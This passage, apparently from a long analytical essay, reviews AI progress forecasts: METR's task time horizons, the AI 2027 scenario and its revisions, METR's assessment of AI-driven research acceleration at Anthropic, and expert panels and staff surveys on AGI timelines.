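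A separate forecast of Cotra's supports her original judgement. She predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166. Newer models have since scored higher. Progress for the year was therefore close to the trend she began with. Her March revision gave a lot of weight to a single measurement whose confidence interval included almost no progress.

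### Tidy tasks and messy work

One objection to METR's trend is that a long horizon on its tasks overstates what AI can do in an ordinary job. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers, while an employee may have to work out what a customer wants or remember why colleagues rejected the obvious solution last year. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

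METR has itself found evidence for this. In its original paper, models did much worse on messier tasks. It later found that models also scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. A maintainer may still reject code that passes every test.

The November report added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, but the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the observation by OpenAI's Pachocki that training improves easily measured abilities fastest, and research judgment is hard to measure because it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

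Models are improving at this work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But METR had too few such tasks to establish a doubling time.

Results from real workplaces also show a large gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real research work, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He got those estimates by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, so the conversion could account for some of the gap.

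The success rates that OpenAI published for its research agents allow a rough check. Drawing METR's type of curve through each month's rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved. Still, the calculation matches Naam's figure of 16 minutes. It also suggests that agents got much better at long tasks in those seven months without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

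Some failures may have nothing to do with a task's length. Suppose 15% of real jobs are impossible as described, or depend on something the agent cannot find out. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, the agent must then complete 94% of the others. On a typical METR curve, where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. Naam's figures may therefore partly measure how well people specify work. If so, they would still describe the results customers get, but would be a poor measure of a model's ability.

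The disagreement matters most for forecasts if the gap is growing. METR's 27 hours is about twelve times the 2.2 hours on OpenAI's tasks. If both figures double every 3.6 months, the figure for messy work will stay 13 months behind. If the messy-work figure doubles only every five months, as the 50% figures above imply, METR's figure will be about 44 times the messy-work figure in two years.

The evidence is mixed. One version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found similar doubling times on messier and tidier tasks, and METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting levels. But Naam thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are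 harder to check. In July the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) called the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it included a real café and a shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### The next two quarters

A product team can use the trend to estimate how much more often an agent will complete a job it already attempts. The table shows how today's success rate would change in six months, assuming a typical METR curve.

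| Success today | In six months, doubling every 7 months | In six months, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 50% | 63% | 73% |
| 80% | 87% | 92% |

The same method would have worked fairly well for OpenAI. Its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. From that figure, the method predicts 35–49% by October, and the actual rate was 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the method predicts 21–32%, slightly below the actual 35%. The bottom row of the table deserves less trust because the remaining failures may come from vague instructions or missing information, which a better model won't fix.

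A team should therefore take the rate of improvement from METR but measure the starting point on its own work. METR's 27-hour figure doesn't mean that an agent can do three days of a company's accounts. A team that already retests each new model on its own jobs, as Claude Code's does, can check whether its work is following the trend just by recording how long each job took a person. Over six months, the choice between the two doubling times changes most of these predictions by only about ten percentage points, but over several years the error from choosing the wrong one grows much larger.

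### Why no horizon amounts to superintelligence

METR measures whether AI can complete work that a skilled person could also complete, given enough time. A superintelligence would have to outdo the best humans, so there is no particular time horizon at which a model becomes superintelligent. A model could complete year-long programming projects and still be worse than METR's staff at deciding what to test.

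METR's scale can't measure some of the most impressive achievements, because it relies on how long tasks take people. Nobody could have timed a person proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it. METR could ask an expert to estimate the time, but the estimate would depend more on the expert than on the difficulty of the proof.

Very long tasks are also hard to define. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra argues that most large projects can be partly divided in the same way. Debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work splits fairly well, and companies always split work that would take one person years. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out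 the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task.

How precisely a task is specified matters as much as its length. By March 2026 agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although the best measured horizon was 12 hours. Cotra attributes this difference to how precisely those tasks were specified. One model can therefore have a horizon of months on precisely specified work, about a day on METR's tasks, and two hours on a researcher's ordinary requests. A forecaster who uses horizons to predict a date for superintelligence has to decide which of these to extrapolate and how long a horizon would indicate superintelligence.

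## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a forecast of superintelligence as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes, almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is better than every human at every task by the end of 2027. It gives many concrete numbers so that people can later check who was right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since moved their dates later, then earlier, then much earlier.

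### From automated coding to superintelligence

The first part of AI 2027 mostly extends trends that existed when it was written. In mid-2025, computer-using agents exist but few people use them, while coding agents start to change how programmers work. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without it. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so overall progress is about 25% faster. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do the job of its best programmer, and runs 200,000 copies of it.

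From then on, AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divided this process into four milestones. For each, it estimated how much faster AI software would improve with AI's help, and how long humans alone would need to reach the next milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of software progress | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone |
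|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times normal | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

The speed-up shortens decades of research to months. Work that would take human researchers 19 years takes nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The speed rises during this step, so the forecasters' median estimate for it was about four months.

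AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. It guesses that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

The last steps depend on guesswork. For the 95-year step, the forecasters' 80% interval ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Even assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They warned that the scenario was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Grading the predictions for 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly tests how well the forecasters extended trends, and gives little evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research.

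### Why the authors chose 2027

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as the date the team expected. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's most likely single year, but that their medians were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think that AI will probably take longer. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. For the superhuman coder alone, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for forecasters at FutureSearch, which co-wrote the document.

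Some of these dates depended heavily on an assumption that nobody could check at the time. One method extended METR's task time horizon, starting from 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025 and doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, a little over 16 doublings away. At a steady rate that takes 73 months, which gives April 2031. But Lifland also put a 45% chance on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, *n* doublings take

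4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

and the date moves forward three years, to April 2028. The formula never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is. On this assumption AI would reach a horizon of a million years by December 2028, so the assumption has to fail somewhere. Lifland and colleagues later gave disagreement over this curve as one reason for adding other methods.

### The authors grade themselves

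In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 100% meant on schedule. Their overall figure was about 65%. They raised it to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

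| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The worst of these misses was the coding score, which rose 2.5 points from 72% instead of the predicted 13 points. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test. They predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%.

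Some of the predictions without numbers held up well. AI 2027 predicted that few people would regularly use agents to order a takeaway or update a budget in 2025, while coding agents would take on much larger jobs. This described the year better than Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce, which didn't distinguish between the two kinds of agent.

The forecasters graded their own predictions and had a lot of discretion. They got 58–66% when they averaged across categories of prediction and 75% when they averaged the individual predictions. Measured task length had grown at 104% of the pace in their model, but only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that readers saw in April 2025. They also marked AI's effect on research as behind schedule, largely because they had lowered their estimate of what that effect had been in early 2025. Still, they led with a figure from the lower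 end of their results and published the spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculations.

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder appears 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 90%, it would arrive in May 2027. These dates assume a constant pace relative to the scenario, which is doubtful because the scenario's later progress comes from a feedback loop that had barely started in 2025. Real AI companies could match every prediction for 2025 and still never get the loop going.

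### Later dates, then earlier ones

The table shows the two lead forecasters' medians. The rows for 2025 mix several definitions of very capable AI. The rows from 2026 onward refer to the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would value more than its human programmers.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Summer 2025 | 2029 | About 2032 |
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
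| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo attributed his first delay to better models of the problem and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Then the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt forecasting model, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The group had also found a bug in the old model that exaggerated these early speed-ups and changed its median by about nine months.

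In April 2026 the forecast dates reversed direction and moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's enlarged set of tasks and the strong results of new models such as Opus 4.6, and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut was a judgement about what the measurements meant, and no new measurement required it. It removed 1.6 doublings, which at four months each account for about six months of his year-and-a-half shift.

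According to the August update, the forecasts had changed little, although Kokotajlo's median was about half a year earlier. At the time, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all thought a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive during 2027.

A forecaster who never revised a forecast would be ignoring evidence. But someone who based a five-year plan on Lifland's median would have had to rewrite it three times in eighteen months, first for a later date and then for two earlier ones. The November revision then made the plan obsolete again.

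### Were companies trying to automate research?

FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, doubted the AI 2027 scenario for a largely commercial reason. The scenario's feedback loop requires at least one leading company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own use, but FutureSearch thought companies might find serving customers more attractive. Its forecasters expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors expected.

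In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (October 2025), FutureSearch reviewed the AI companies individually and found that only Anthropic was concentrating on using coding agents to speed up research. OpenAI had moved towards consumers, with a video app and shopping features, though it had also built a coding agent. Google DeepMind hadn't changed much. Meta and xAI were putting effort into AI companions. FutureSearch called this light evidence that automated research would take much longer to arrive than in the AI 2027 scenario.

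Checking this was sensible, since a forecast that depends on an investment should fail if companies don't make it. But the companies changed their priorities quickly. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had announced its research intern and was prioritizing recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic had made the core of its business plan. Futunn, an investors' news feed, quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.

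FutureSearch also argued that Anthropic, if it turned out to be the real OpenBrain, might slow down when its models became dangerous, because it was the most safety-conscious company. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for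 free.

The main public measurement of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said that it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

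METR then had to decide how much of this was due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Applying the 80% to the measured speed-up gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

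which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used. With METR's low value of 1.3 the same sum gives 1.24, and with its high value of 3 it gives 2.6. The first would be a modest help to researchers and the second a transformation of their work.

Outsiders can't check the most important steps. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of what might slow research down next. METR could at least disclose where redactions had affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected.

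The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

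METR's figures give this some support. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, as one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up. METR said the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to tests than its rivals'. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, though the redacted evidence may.

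### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of much more than two. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, and AI hadn't made computing power grow faster. Algorithms would therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

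labour speed-up = (algorithm speed-up)²

so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough answer was ten times, as though each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve times, which Cotra thought matched her estimate surprisingly well. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers have often overestimated their own uplift and the true figure could easily be half or double her estimate. If the true uplift were four times, then by the same formula algorithms would improve twice as fast, and overall progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast if algorithms account for half of it.

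### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged that they might already have crossed the threshold.

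Anthropic then changed its share-offering documents within days. An amendment in early November stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and another, filed on 10 November, stated that it had met it. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current ones do. The day before that filing, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the one in the filing is a forecast rather than an assessment of that model.

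In August, Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration sound smaller than its private estimates did, even though a company selling shares has a reason to describe its progress as fast. The November statement is good evidence of what its managers believed but much weaker evidence that they were right, since they were relying on models that outsiders hadn't seen.

### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

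Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's estimate into dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

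The four methods give similar dates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were unrelated. All four rely on data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of other companies or may measure itself generously.

The last method relies on a small share of the model's runs. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three authors' versions, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. When a model gives so low a probability to what happened, the few runs that match it may not describe the world well either. The authors spent part of their post looking for what had gone wrong with the model.

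The size of the surprise is also a reason to question the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance. A study like METR's would report one 80% of the time if it were real and, through some error, 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the study, the forecaster should believe in the speed-up with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If false alarms happened only 2% of the time, the answer would be about 63%. So moving most of the way to METR's figure makes sense only for someone who thinks the study is very unlikely to be wrong, or who never fully trusted the 4%. The authors had reason to trust the study, because METR had seen far more than it could publish, and reason to doubt the 4%, because they knew their own model was crude.

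If METR's estimate holds up, the AI 2027 forecasters' largest revision was a mistake. They moved their dates back in December 2025 partly because they assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation, and METR's estimate contradicts that assumption. The forecasters calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times put actual progress five months ahead of the original scenario, even though progress on the scenario's other measures was behind.

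The AI 2027 team wants governments and companies to pause or slow AI development, and forecasting an early date helps that case. But the team published later dates throughout 2025, even though they made the case look less urgent, so its policy views don't fully explain its forecasts.

### Faster progress or an intelligence explosion

Automating AI research wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

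The second claim depends on how much further improvement each round of AI improving AI makes possible. If each round is half as large as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first round. If each round is at least as large as the one before, progress continues until something else stops it. A doubled pace in 2026 is compatible with either case.

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, the extra labour raises the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger. The second could still fail, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a matching rise in computing power rules out the view that experiments were already the limit, but they could become the limit at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up. He is only slightly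 more confident in the third stage than he was before.

Under his scheme, the faster progress would matter even if nostalgebraist's explanation were right. If AI labour didn't cause the acceleration, something else made progress easier, and that is evidence for a stronger third stage. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about whether the loop of AI improving AI will sustain itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked them in November how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI with fixed computing power and little new data from the outside world can keep finding large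 improvements. He says the evidence isn't strong enough to be highly confident that ten years of progress will happen in six months. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects the faster research that follows to remove current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than it may seem, and both think the chance of an explosion is high enough that governments need a plan. The outcome will be only weak evidence of whose judgement was better. If Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion before 2029 is taken as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo by a factor of 2.5, and its absence would favour Erdil by a factor of only 1.6.

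Their expectations for 2027 differ more. Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If AI has only the abilities Erdil expects by the end of 2027 and people still run AI research, Kokotajlo will have to move his dates later again.

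## Forecasting panels, staff surveys and published scorecards

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both put their views on record, but two people are too few to show whether AI builders forecast better than outside observers. Several organisations ask hundreds of people the same questions and grade the answers by rules fixed in advance. The organisers choose the questions. Respondents can sometimes skip one, but they can't quietly drop an answer that turns out to be wrong.

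### The AI 2025 survey

The website AI Digest ran a survey of this kind from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking 421 people what AI would do by the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

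| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
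| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents underestimated the Cybench score, partly because some thought labs would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Late respondents had an advantage over early ones, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The match on RE-Bench was also partly luck, because the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the test's seven problems, and other models might have scored higher.

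The biggest miss was on revenue, which came to nearly twice the median forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth from the figure given, and the same growth from the right figure would have produced $21.8 billion. Stale data therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold. Patel had written that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI points out that revenue in 2025 exceeded both groups' expectations.

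Cotra came third in the survey, but she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and four questions asked respondents for the probability that a given rating would rise during 2025. The median answers were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median answers had an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Nobody could grade the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

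Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 forecast higher test scores than other respondents, but they were no more accurate. Someone can also expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that they mean much, as Erdil does. Forecasting test scores well for a year is therefore little help in deciding whose long-run date to believe. The organisers have repeated the exercise in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which adds a question about uplift.

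### Mathematics came early

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier and more formal contest from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and rewarded them for accuracy. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, grades 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

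Both groups badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Both groups made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

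In 2025 the institute started a regular panel, which also underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later, though a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year.

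McLau had also given a probability of 60%, but for 2025. The proof appeared less than eleven months after his deadline and about 14 years before the panel's. Yet the panel gets the better Brier score, 0.16 against his 0.36, because the score depends only on whether the event happens before the deadline. To compare bold and cautious forecasters fairly, each would need to give probabilities for several dates.

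### The panel's dates for AGI

The panel expects much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. In spring 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. The survey used a strict definition of AGI: AI that outdoes the leading professionals of 2025 in every desk job. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the assumption holds gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065.

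The Forecasting Research Institute published one median for all the experts, so the result doesn't show whether those in industry expected AGI sooner than the others did.

The panel's own opinion decides whether AGI exists, and questions settled this way are easy to misread. For an earlier question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported these shares as probabilities. It changed its wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that, in an election, a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning, and her chance may be much higher.

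The panel has come to expect more from AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

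Even after this shift, the panel expected slower progress than METR soon measured. When the spring survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. On METR's oldest and slowest trend, with a doubling every seven months, that would take about 17 months, until September 2027. The panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but no slowdown had appeared by the autumn.

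The institute's next two surveys covered AI's dangers (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and its benefits (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The panel gave its 2050 median before the Riemann proof and METR's study of Anthropic, so it might well give an earlier date now.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees, and the research firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers. Further figures come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

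| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
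| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The last row shows growth that the researchers calculated by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, not growth that anyone forecast directly.

These percentages are uncertain. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so perhaps a quarter to a third of them replied, and keen believers may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also left out the adults who said they didn't know, who made up 12–21% of the sample depending on the question. Including them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the figure was 44%. But none of these adjustments comes close to eliminating the gap of 52 percentage points.

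The staff's answer on discoveries already looks better. Three months after the poll, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. A determined sceptic could still call the question open, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the survey had no criterion for "Nobel-level".

### Why insiders expect faster progress

Anthropic's employees see far more of AI than most people do. By August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Sacher and colleagues also think experience explains much of the gap between staff and the public. Both groups drew almost the same link between AI doing their own jobs and higher unemployment, so they don't seem to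 have different theories of the economy.

But employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could do at the time and disagreed about the pace of progress. If employees expected more simply because they had used better models, they should have rated existing AI more highly too. Early access could still explain the disagreement, because someone who has worked with four or five successive models has experienced that progress in a way an occasional user hasn't.

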